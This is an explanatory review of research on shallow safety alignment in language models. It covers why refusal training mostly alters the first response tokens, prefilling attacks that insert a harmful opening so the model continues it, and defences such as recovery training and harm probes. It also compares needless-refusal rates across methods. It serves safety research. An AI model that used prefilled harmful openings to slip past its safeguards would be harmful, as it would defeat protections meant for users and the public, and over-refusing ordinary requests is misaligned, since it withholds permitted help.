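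If the response depends on the trace and not on the steering, the early plan affects the response mainly by shaping the written reasoning. If the response depends on the steering regardless of the trace, the plan affects the response without going through the written reasoning. The experiment would work even for a prompt the model always refuses, as long as steering at the end of the prompt is strong enough to change what the model writes.

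## Why does safety training mostly change the first tokens?

In some reasoning models, the first sentence of the reasoning can determine whether the model refuses. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that the opening matters just as much in ordinary chat models, because safety training changes a base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a response, which is enough to produce a basic refusal. They call this shallow safety alignment.

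### Giving a base model the first words of a refusal

Qi and colleagues first tested how much the opening words alone affect whether an answer is harmful. They gave the same 330 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, then repeated the test with the first words of the answer already filled in. GPT-4 judged whether the finished answers were harmful.

| First words of the answer | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
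|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a prefilled opening, the chat versions of the same models gave harmful answers to 0 and 2.1 percent of the instructions, so a five-word opening brought the base models close to the chat models. According to Qi and colleagues, a base model has already learned from ordinary text to continue a refusal once it has started one.

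Safety training could succeed by changing only the opening. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training cuts the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.0005, the whole answer becomes a thousand times less likely, even if the model's later predictions don't change. The risk is that an answer that begins some other way can still go on to comply.

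### Comparing two models token by token

To find out whether real training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model one position at a time. Both models receive the same instruction and the same beginning of an answer, and each assigns probabilities to the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much these probabilities differ:

KL = Σᵥ A(v) log [A(v) / B(v)]

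Here A(v) and B(v) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the models agree exactly, the KL divergence is zero. Suppose the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 as the first token and the base model gives it 0.1. If we treat all other tokens as one and use natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or about 1.76. If the chat model gives a later token a probability of 0.6 and the base model gives it 0.5, the KL divergence there is only about 0.02.

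The comparison used harmful answers written by a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused. For both Llama and Gemma, the KL divergence between the chat and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later. After those tokens, the chat models predicted each next token of a harmful answer much as the base models did.

Qi and colleagues suggest a reason for each of the two main kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, and people don't naturally write examples that start to give harmful help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own responses and is trained on the reward scores they receive. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful beginning, so it gets almost no feedback on what to do after one.

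The comparison is limited because a chat model differs from its base model in much more than safety. Chat training also teaches it to answer questions in the style of an assistant, which probably affects the opening of every reply. Lyu and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues showing that the effects of alignment training in general shrink as a response gets longer. So an early peak on harmful prompts isn't enough to show an effect specific to safety.

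### Measurements on newer models

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, using harmful prompts from the same collection. The KL divergence was about 1.8 at the start of the response and about 0.5 later.

That is a clear drop, but 0.5 is not a negligible difference. Suppose the base model gives a harmful word a 40 percent chance and the chat model never writes it, with all other words keeping their relative probabilities. The KL divergence is then log(1/0.6), or about 0.51. Differences in punctuation and headings could also produce a value this high, because KL divergence measures only the size of a change, whether or not the change relates to harm.

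In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured the effect on harmful text more directly. They started from versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose refusals other developers had removed. They trained these models with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of responses, which raises the probability of the safe response in each pair relative to the harmful one. They then measured how much this training lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 harmful responses that they hadn't used in training.

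With standard DPO, the average reduction between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3, which corresponds to making each harmful token about 27 times less probable. Kumar and colleagues use this figure only as a baseline for their own method, which reaches further, but it shows that ordinary safety training can have a large effect on later tokens. DPO may affect these tokens more than supervised fine-tuning does because it lowers the probability of complete harmful responses. However, the 200 responses came from the same collection as the training data, so part of the reduction may reflect the collection's style rather than its harmfulness.

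Training a model to reason about safety can change its predictions throughout a response, not just in the first tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that after such training, the KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general prompts.

These curves may also be affected by which tokens appear at which positions. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a useful control for this in Qwen3-0.6B: subtracting the average divergence at the positions where a token occurs from the average for that token. The other studies here report results by position without separating the effects of token and position. They also cover only fairly small open models, because the comparison requires a base model and the companies behind the strongest chat models don't release theirs.

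### When the rest of a refusal is easy to predict

Qi and colleagues' explanation concerns text that is missing from training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on the refusals that training includes. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on every token of a refusal. But once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of what follows, so it has little left to learn from the later tokens.

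Safety training mostly changes the first tokens because the loss produces larger gradients there. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token, and its gradient with respect to that token's score (its logit) has size 1 − p. Suppose the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the first token of its answer to a harmful request. The gradient at that logit has size 0.98, so training strongly increases the probability of "I". A few tokens later, after "I cannot fulfill your", the base model might give "request" a probability of 0.95. The gradient there is only 0.05, about a twentieth as large.

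Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Its central assumption, which they call autoregressive consistency, is that once enough of a response is given, the rest is almost certain under the base model. Formally, for any small number ε there is a position after which the model gives every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. This has to hold for both the refusals and the harmful answers in the safety data.

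From this they prove that later tokens contribute little to the gradient, at most in proportion to √ε. The first training step therefore hardly changes the model's later predictions. Those predictions stay almost as certain as before, so the next step hardly changes them either. By repeating this argument over a fixed number of steps, they conclude that the trained model's predictions stay close to the base model's at all later positions. The proof covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but it requires the learning rate to be small enough for the number of steps, which limits how far training can move the weights in total.

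### How certain are base models in practice?

Lyu and colleagues tested the assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They measured the probability that the base model gave to each actual next token. For both kinds of response, this probability rose sharply over the first few positions and then levelled off near 0.5.

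They argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many different wordings would work equally well. They describe the result as evidence for a softer version of the theorem's assumption, not as verification of the assumption itself. That is fair, but the difference greatly affects how much the theory explains. If the average probability is 0.5, the average size of the gradient at the correct token's logit is also 0.5. In the example above, later tokens would then have about half the gradient of the first token instead of a twentieth.

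The theorem's bound is also uninformative at this level. The proof shows that the sensitivity of the next-token probabilities to changes in the logits is at most √(2ε), which is 1 when ε = 0.5. But this sensitivity can never exceed 0.5 for any set of probabilities, so the bound adds no constraint. It is informative only when the model gives the correct token a probability above 0.875.

There are also many more later tokens than early ones. One of Qi and colleagues' examples is a 325-token refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Five opening tokens with gradients of 0.98 add up to about 5, while 320 later tokens with gradients of 0.5 add up to 160. These sums are only a rough guide, since gradients from different tokens can point in different directions and partly cancel. The gradients from the opening tokens probably all push the model from answering towards refusing, whereas those from the later tokens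 mostly push it towards one wording of a refusal over another. So the model may learn quite a lot from the later tokens, but little of it concerns whether to refuse.

For supervised fine-tuning, the theory also doesn't quite match the measurements it is meant to explain. The training text consists of refusals, so the theorem is about later tokens in refusals, but Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence on harmful answers, which this kind of training never uses. Even if every refusal token had a large gradient, the model would still not have been trained on how to respond partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues' simpler explanation, that the training data lacks examples of this, seems to account for the measurements better.

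DPO does use harmful answers, so the theorem applies directly to the text on which researchers measure the effect. But in Kumar and colleagues' DPO experiments, harmful tokens well into the response became far less probable. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumptions don't hold exactly in real models, but it suggests that the effect it describes is fairly weak in practice.

### Does position itself weaken learning?

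Bach and colleagues also attribute shallow alignment to gradients that weaken over the course of a response, but they explain the weakening by a token's position rather than its predictability. Later tokens depend on more context, which they think dilutes the gradient as it passes back through attention. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the computation at early positions receives gradients from more parts of the loss than the computation at later positions does. Training therefore ends before it has fully changed the model's later predictions, which they call incomplete learning.

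The second point is correct that early hidden states receive extra gradients from later predictions, which is how a later word such as "accountant" can shape the hidden state at "financial". But those gradients train early hidden states to help with later predictions, not specifically to predict early tokens better, so it isn't clear why they would concentrate the change in output at the beginning. A transformer also uses the same weights at every position, so no weights are specific to the opening.

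The first point is doubtful because the gradient at a token's logit is 1 − p wherever the token appears, and it passes back through the same number of layers at position 200 as at position 2. Comparing equally predictable tokens at different positions would test whether position or predictability explains the smaller gradients. If the gradients still shrank at later positions, position would matter in its own right; otherwise, predictability would be the better explanation.

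Bach and colleagues looked for where learning is incomplete by counting what they call base-favoured tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. On harmful prompts they found about 45 of these per position near the start of the response and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 on ordinary instructions. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words rather than anything harmful.

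These counts are hard to interpret as signs of incomplete learning. Probabilities add up to 1, so whenever two models differ, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. A harmful word that safety training had successfully suppressed would also count as base-favoured. Bach and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change of model. The counts on ordinary instructions are still useful as a control. They also fall as the response goes on, which is further evidence that part of the early peak comes from chat training in general.

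### Tokens that decide whether a response is harmful

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a proof that takes into account what a token means for safety, which predictability and position do not. The proof covers training in which a model writes its own responses, each response is scored for harm between 0 and 1, and the goal is to lower the average score without moving too far from the base model.

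Let hₜ be the expected harm of the complete response once the model has written its first t tokens, averaged over all the ways it might continue. This is what researchers estimate when they resample a reply from a given point to measure commitment. Young proves that the gradient from position t is

Gₜ = E[Cov(hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))]

where yₜ is the token at that position, ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the model's weights, and the covariance runs over the possible choices of yₜ. Training can thus reduce harm at a position only if some next tokens lead to more harm than others. If the response will be equally harmful whatever comes next, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing. Young calls the last position that still makes a difference the harm horizon.

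In this account, a token after the horizon gets no gradient from the harm score, even if it is very surprising. For example, the model may be very uncertain whether to write "request" or "question" in the middle of a refusal, but the choice doesn't affect harm. This account fits the measured probabilities better than one in which later tokens must be nearly certain.

Real responses are unlikely to have a sharp horizon. Suppose half of a model's responses to a request are harmful and score 1, while the rest score 0, so the variance of the score is 0.25. If the opening words raise the expected harm to 0.9 in half the responses and lower it to 0.1 in the others, the opening accounts for a variance of 0.16, or 64 percent of the total. Later tokens can still change the outcome, and they account for the remaining 36 percent. Some of Qi and colleagues' base models, for example, gave a harmful answer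 even after an apology. Young also shows that, in such cases, the gradient at a position shrinks along with that position's share of the variance.

The horizon also depends on how harm is scored. If any harmful answer scores 1, the outcome may be fixed after a sentence. If a detailed answer counts as more harmful than a vague one, every further detail changes the expected harm, and the horizon moves to the end of the response. Young treats the score as given but acknowledges that a real reward model may have its own horizon because of how its developers trained it.

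Young also explains why the KL divergence may not fall to zero. All positions share the same weights, so training that changes the opening will also disturb later predictions. According to the proof, any disturbance beyond the horizon is unrelated to harm. If so, a chat model should still differ somewhat from its base model late in a harmful answer, but be no more likely to return to refusing. Testing this would require measuring both the KL divergence and the probability of returning to a refusal at each position, because a KL divergence of 0.5 could reflect either a real safeguard or a change of style.

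### Where the change appears and where the decision is made

These theories and measurements concern a model's output. They don't show that a shallowly aligned model decides whether to refuse based on its first few tokens, or that it hardly assesses the request.

Two chat models could begin 99 percent of their replies to harmful requests with "I", compared with 5 percent for their base model, but do so for different reasons. The first reacts to alarming words in the request, while the second represents roughly what its answer would contain and detects that it would be dangerous. At the first token, both would have the same KL divergence from the base model, about 2.9 nats if all other tokens are counted as one. If both then continued with the same stock phrase, the rest of the refusal wouldn't distinguish them either.

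Qi and colleagues gave base models the opening words of a refusal for every instruction, and every instruction was harmful. Supplying the words leads to a refusal, but the experiment leaves out how a model determines when to produce them itself. A usable chat model has to begin that way when asked how to poison someone, but not when asked about poisonous mushrooms.

Training a model on the first token of a refusal, such as "I", also trains how it computes the hidden states for the entire request. A change that looks shallow in the outputs can therefore involve a good deal of new computation on the prompt. This agrees with the earlier evidence that probes can read a harm judgment at the end of the instruction and a refusal plan at the last prompt token.

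The peak also moves if the model states its decision later in its response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment before a token that marks its decision. The divergence between this model and an unaligned counterpart is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades. This suggests that the peak marks where the decision appears in the text. In a model that replies immediately, that is the first few words, regardless of how much computation came before them.

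A model can have information about harm available while writing a harmful answer, even if that information does little to change what it writes next. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker tokens that normally open the assistant's turn at various depths in a response and applies linear probes to their hidden states. The deeper the markers, the more clearly these hidden states separate harmful responses from harmless ones. The hidden states of the response's own tokens give a much weaker signal.

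## Can safety training be made to hold later in the response?

A model can represent its own text as harmful and still keep writing it. Several groups have tried to fix this by making safety training "deeper", but they use that word in two senses.

### Two meanings of depth

Safety training can be deep in two senses, and training can increase either without the other. The first is how far into a response safety training still changes what the model is likely to write, which KL divergence curves measure. The second is what the model's decision to refuse is based on. A model may refuse because of what the request means or what the answer would contain, or because certain words in the request make a stock opening likely.

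| | Training mainly changes the first few tokens | Training changes the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision rests on alarming words and a stock opening** | The model refuses to explain how to shoot a bride in low light. If it has already begun to answer a truly dangerous question, it carries on. | The model can break off at any point, but alarming words set it off. It abandons a bread recipe at the warning about killing the yeast. |
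| **The decision rests on content** | The model recalls that page 12 of the Harrow notebook has an abusive verse and declines to quote it. If the reply already contains the first line, it completes the verse. | The model declines to quote page 12. If it starts a verse that turns abusive halfway through, it stops there. |

A high KL divergence late in a response puts a model in the right-hand column but doesn't show which row the model belongs in.

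### Why one good forecast is not enough

Even if a model forms an accurate forecast of its answer before the first token, the forecast probably would not protect the rest of the response unless something used it again. This inference rests on two considerations.

Later tokens can attend to the hidden states that carry the model's forecast of where the response is heading. But ordinary safety training does little to teach the model to use that forecast once a harmful answer is under way, because such training includes almost no harmful answers that turn into refusals.

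The other is that a forecast covers all the answers a model might give, and sampling then picks one of them. Suppose a user asks for a thriller set in a chemistry laboratory, and 3 in 100 of the stories the model might write contain usable instructions. The best possible forecast at the last prompt token is a 3 percent risk, whichever story follows. Refusing on that basis would block 97 harmless stories for every three harmful ones. Distinguishing them requires checking the story as the model writes it.

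*ShallowDefend* provides some evidence for this view. Its models write an explicit decision to comply or refuse before they reply. The researchers set the decision to "refuse" and tested what happened when harmful text followed it. In models instructed but not trained to use this format, a few harmful tokens removed most of the protection, even though the decision to refuse was still in the text. Training made the protection fade much more slowly in Llama-3.1-8B, but helped only slightly in Qwen3-8B. A written decision differs from a forecast in the hidden states, but it should be at least as easy for the model to use when generating later tokens.

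### Training a model to recover

The 2024 paper that first described shallow safety alignment also proposed a remedy. Its training data included 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. About half the time, the model learned to refuse immediately, as in ordinary safety training. In the other cases, called recovery examples, the response began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the model learned to break off and refuse. The data also included ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own answers from before this training, to preserve its other behaviour.

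In a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the original model went on to produce harmful content 57.0 percent of the time after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, while the retrained model did so 4.5 percent of the time. Retraining also increased the KL divergence from the base model at later token positions. On a general test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

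Recovery training clearly affects more positions in the response, but it's less clear that it makes the decision depend on content. Every training example with a harmful instruction ends in a refusal and every ordinary one ends in an answer, so a model could succeed by reacting to alarming words.

The protection also weakens as the harmful text gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports tests on a version of Gemma-2-9B with this kind of training. After 500 tokens of harmful text, it returned to refusing in 47 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3 percent for the original model. The longest harmful beginning in the original recipe was 100 tokens, so the effect extends beyond the trained positions. But just 50 steps of ordinary instruction training cut the refusal rate after 100 tokens from 90 to 10 percent.

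Recovery examples put harmful text only at the start of a response. Lyu and colleagues want a model to recover wherever such text appears. For each harmful instruction, they build 32 partial responses that contain harmful text at different points, and give each one a score:

Φ = H − R

The score is H − R, where H is the average log-probability per token of continuing the harmful answer and R is the same average for the most likely of four short refusals. If H is −0.5 and R is −2.0, the score is 1.5 and the model strongly favours the harmful answer. If H is −1.0 and R is −0.8, the score is −0.2 and the model slightly favours refusing. Lyu and colleagues train the model to refuse from the partial response with the highest score, so training targets the cases the model currently handles worst.

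They compared this with two other kinds of training on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The ranges below cover stretches of harmful text 25 to 100 tokens long.

| Training | Harmful answers when harmful text appears partway through | Harmful answers when it appears at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 77 to 86% | 75 to 84% |
| Recovery examples | 18 to 34% | 4 to 21% |
| Worst cases | 3 to 6% | 7 to 21% |

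Training on recovery examples and worst-case training both did far better than training on ordinary refusals. Worst-case training clearly improved on recovery examples when harmful text appeared partway through a response, but not when it appeared at the start. In the latter case, Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers 14 to 29 percent of the time after worst-case training, compared with 7 to 23 percent after training on recovery examples. Both methods also did worse as the harmful text grew longer. The models therefore still seem to learn partly where harmful text tends to appear. The comparison may be unfair to recovery examples, because Lyu and colleagues always used 50 harmful tokens for them, whereas the original recipe varied the number.

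Bach and colleagues extend safety training without teaching the model to recover. At each position of a harmful answer, they find the 100 tokens that the base model favours most relative to the chat model. They then train the model to imitate a "teacher" while penalising large scores for these tokens. The teacher's score for each token is 1.2 times the chat model's score minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates the differences between the two.

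After a harmful beginning, the share of harmful answers fell from 90 to 15 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 96 to 16 percent in Qwen3-8B, but only from 86 to 44 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the penalised tokens are punctuation and common words, so the method could change many positions without teaching the model anything about harm. However, of 384 replies by Qwen3-8B, the number that were safe and explicitly discussed safety rose from 9 to 196, which suggests that the method does more than disrupt the harmful text.

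### Checking the response as it grows

The method in *Any-Depth Alignment* checks a response at regular intervals, such as every 25 or 100 tokens, without changing the model's weights. At each check, software makes a temporary copy of the response so far and adds the assistant's marker tokens. In one version, the model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens, and the software stops the real response if those tokens contain a refusal. In the other, a linear probe reads the hidden state at the markers, and the software stops the response if the probe detects harm. The researchers trained the probe on about 30,000 conversations.

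In Gemma-2-9B, the version that looks for a refusal caught 79 to 94 percent of cases after 500 tokens of harmful text, and the probe caught at least 99.7 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, normally refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 harmful tokens. With the markers added, it refused more than 95 percent of the time even after 500.

The probe also worked well on a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when the software added the markers. In that model, information about harm was decodable but didn't reliably lead to a refusal. The probe was much harder to undo than recovery training. After 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction training, it still caught more than 99 percent of cases at 100 tokens.

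The signal at the markers probably depends mostly on text already written, because it grows clearer further into the response. If the model had a complete forecast from the start, the signal should be strong before the first token, but in Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless conversations overlapped heavily at that point. This is only weak evidence against a forecast, because the researchers measured the overlap after compressing each hidden state to two numbers, which can hide a difference present in the full vector.

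A system can also consult a second model at every token. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to sort requests into harmful, harmless and uncertain. Harmful requests get a fixed refusal, and a copy of the model trained on recovery examples answers the harmless ones. For uncertain requests, the system compares the original model's next-token probabilities with the copy's. If they differ sharply, the system takes the token from the copy. Otherwise, it combines the two sets of probabilities.

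In Llama-3-8B, this reduced the rate of harmful answers after a harmful beginning from 69–82 percent to 3–6 percent. The recovery-trained copy alone did slightly better on this test, at 0.6 percent, but the full system did better on disguised requests. For one kind of disguised request, the copy alone gave harmful answers 6.6 percent of the time and the full system gave none.

### Changing what a refusal depends on

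*HARC* links a model's harm judgment to its refusal plan through the training loss. For a harmful request, the loss includes max(0, m − c), where c is the cosine similarity between a hidden state and the harmfulness direction, and m is the target similarity. The term is zero once c reaches m. An identical term applies to the refusal direction, so the model learns to activate both. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive similarity to either direction.

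The researchers apply these terms at the end of the prompt and again to the average hidden state over the first 32 response tokens. Other parts of the loss train explicit refusals and keep the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones.

Across four kinds of disguised request, harmful answers fell from 43 to 9 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63 to 13 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. For one kind, the rate fell only from 35 to 29 percent in Llama and from 42 to 34 percent in Qwen. The models barely represented those requests as harmful, so the training had little to link to a refusal. Further training on a few harmful examples undoes the method's effect.

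These results don't establish that HARC makes safety hold later in a response. It trains on only the first 32 tokens, or about 25 words. Versions that applied the link only to the prompt or only to the response reduced harmful answers about as much overall as the full method. The main benefit of applying it to both was fewer refusals of harmless requests.

In ShallowDefend, the model begins each reply by assessing in writing what the user really wants and whether helping could cause real harm, and then states its decision. For reinforcement learning, the researchers label each conversation as harmful or harmless based on the starting request they built it from. In the simplest version, the model earns a reward of 1 if its decision matches the label and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise.

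The average share of safe replies across five sets of multi-turn conversations rose from 60 to 90 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 46 to 93 percent in Qwen3-8B. Instructing the models to use the format, without training them, raised the shares to only 66 and 72 percent.

In many reasoning models, most of the written deliberation has little effect on the outcome, so the researchers tested which parts of this format matter by leaving parts out. Without the decision line, safety fell on every test. It fell much less without the assessment, but the model refused more harmless requests, so the assessment seems to help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When the researchers changed the written decision to "comply", the trained models still stayed far safer than the untrained ones, so the written decision isn't the only thing that controls the reply.

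In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) changed the wording of the training responses. A typical refusal has a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that") and a reason. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful ones, and varied whether the responses to the harmful ones contained the statement, the reason or both.

Models trained on reasons alone were much better at recognising harmless requests with alarming wording. Llama-3.1-8B answered 60 percent of one set of these, compared with 41 percent after training on statements and reasons together. When the reasons named the specific action, it answered 72 percent. Training on reasons alone slightly reduced safety on one of two sets of harmful requests, where compliance rose from 2 to 6 percent.

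A stock opening seems to make the model answer fewer harmless requests even when the opening has nothing to do with refusing. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, the model answered only 46 percent of the same harmless requests. A fixed opening may make it easier for a model to link particular words in a request to a particular kind of response.

They tested this by adding the refusal statement only to training responses for requests that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72 percent of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88 percent, while most other categories changed little. The effect was less specific for "money". Answers to harmless "money" questions fell from 60 to 36 percent when "money" was the chosen word, but they also fell to 42 percent when any of the other four words was chosen.

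This is the clearest attempt to change what a refusal depends on. But the experiments test how models respond to different requests, so they provide little evidence about what a model would do once it had started a harmful answer.

### The cost in needless refusals

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on most of these safety measures. In HARC's comparison, a rival method reduced harmful answers in Qwen2.5-7B to 2 percent, but the model refused every harmless request in two test sets. Several of the other studies also used one of these sets, XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming words.

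| Remedy | Model | Needless refusals before | Needless refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Gemma-2-9B | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | Gemma-2-9B | 14.0% | 0.4% stopped by the probe |
| HARC | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 3.5% |
| HARC | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| ShallowDefend, simple reward | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 20.4% |
| ShallowDefend, simple reward | Qwen3-8B | 7.2% | 26.4% |
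| Reasons without refusal statements | Llama-3.1-8B base | 61% | 29% |
| Reasons without refusal statements | Mistral-7B base | 51% | 25% |

The figures aren't comparable across studies. Kim and Kim use "before" to mean training their models on statements and reasons together, and they count partial refusals as refusals. The 0.4 percent for the probe appears to include only the responses that the probe would stop. The method doesn't change how the model replies, so the original 14.0 percent would remain.

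With ShallowDefend, needless refusals at least doubled in both models, though the paper calls the loss of helpfulness modest. On another set of harmless requests, needless refusals rose from 16 to 57 percent in Qwen3-8B. HARC has the best results here, but on a second test its needless refusals in Llama rose from 7.4 to 8.1 percent.

Recovery examples may have worse side effects than the table suggests. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that these examples increased needless refusals in Llama-2. Lyu and colleagues' main experiments count only harmful answers, so they don't measure the side effects of worst-case training.

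### Do any of these remedies look ahead?

Most of the remedies react to text already written. After recovery training, a model stops because the response contains harmful text. The probe in Any-Depth Alignment is also applied to a response in progress. The other version of that method generates up to 20 tokens ahead to check whether the model would refuse if its turn began again, not to see where the current answer is going.

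Lyu and colleagues look ahead only when choosing training examples, using a score that measures how readily the model would continue a harmful answer. The model doesn't have to compute this score, and it still learns to respond to harmful text that has already been written.

HARC and ShallowDefend could use an anticipated answer, because both act partly on a judgment the model makes before replying. ShallowDefend comes closest to this, since it has the model judge whether fulfilling the request could cause harm. But its simplest reward depends only on the decision, so a model that judges the request by its wording gets the same reward whenever the wording is enough to decide correctly. Neither method tests whether the model bases its judgment on an anticipated answer or on the request's wording.

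ShallowDefend's comparisons include MTSA, a method with a look-ahead objective. MTSA replaces an unsafe reply with a safe one, continues the conversation from there, and trains the model according to how much better the later turns go. On Llama-3.1-8B, MTSA and ordinary DPO both produced 69 percent safe replies. On Qwen3-8B, MTSA produced 85 percent against DPO's 80 percent, but refused 38 percent of XSTest questions against DPO's 26 percent. MTSA's look-ahead happens during training and covers whole turns of a conversation. It doesn't require the model to represent its own reply in advance.

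Ordinary reinforcement learning takes later tokens into account in a similar sense, because the score for a complete response affects the probability of its first token. But training on openly harmful requests still does little to make the model anticipate its answer.

Training models to predict several tokens at once might not help if developers applied it to existing safety data. At the last prompt token, the extra heads would mostly learn to predict a stock phrase. In recovery examples, the refusal starts at a random point, so the heads could not learn to predict when the model should stop.

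A more suitable objective would train the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict how harmful the model's answer would be if it complied. Developers could get those answers from a copy of the model that doesn't refuse and have a separate model rate them. They would need many pairs of requests with similar wording but different answers, like the two pages of the notebook. Otherwise, the model could predict well from the request alone.

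### When stopping comes too late or does harm

A check that reads text already written can stop a harmful response only after some of it has appeared. If the check runs every 100 tokens, that could be about 75 words. *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges that a few harmful tokens may get through. How much this matters depends on the content. The first 75 words of a long technical procedure may be of little use, but 75 words could contain a whole abusive verse.

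For text on a screen, the software can simply hold back each stretch until it passes the check. If a model writes 50 tokens per second and the check runs every 25 tokens, this delays the text by about half a second. Each check with the probe adds only about 25 milliseconds, even in long responses. Holding back text doesn't help if a model can send an email or run a program partway through its response, because the action may be impossible to undo. The researchers suggest running the check just before each action.

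Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check wrongly stopped a harmless response 0.1 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, a response with 40 checks would have about a 4 percent chance of being cut off. The probe's low error rates already account for repeated checks, but only on responses as long as those in the tests. A false alarm partway through can also be worse than a refusal at the start. Someone who needs first-aid instructions may be better off with no answer than with one that stops halfway, because they would look elsewhere sooner.

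Even when the alarm is correct, refusing may not be the best response. If one paragraph of the thriller starts to give usable instructions, it would be most helpful to rewrite that paragraph and continue the story. Recovery examples instead teach the model to abandon the whole request. Training examples that return to a safe version of the answer might avoid this, but they would be harder to write because each would have to fit the surrounding text.
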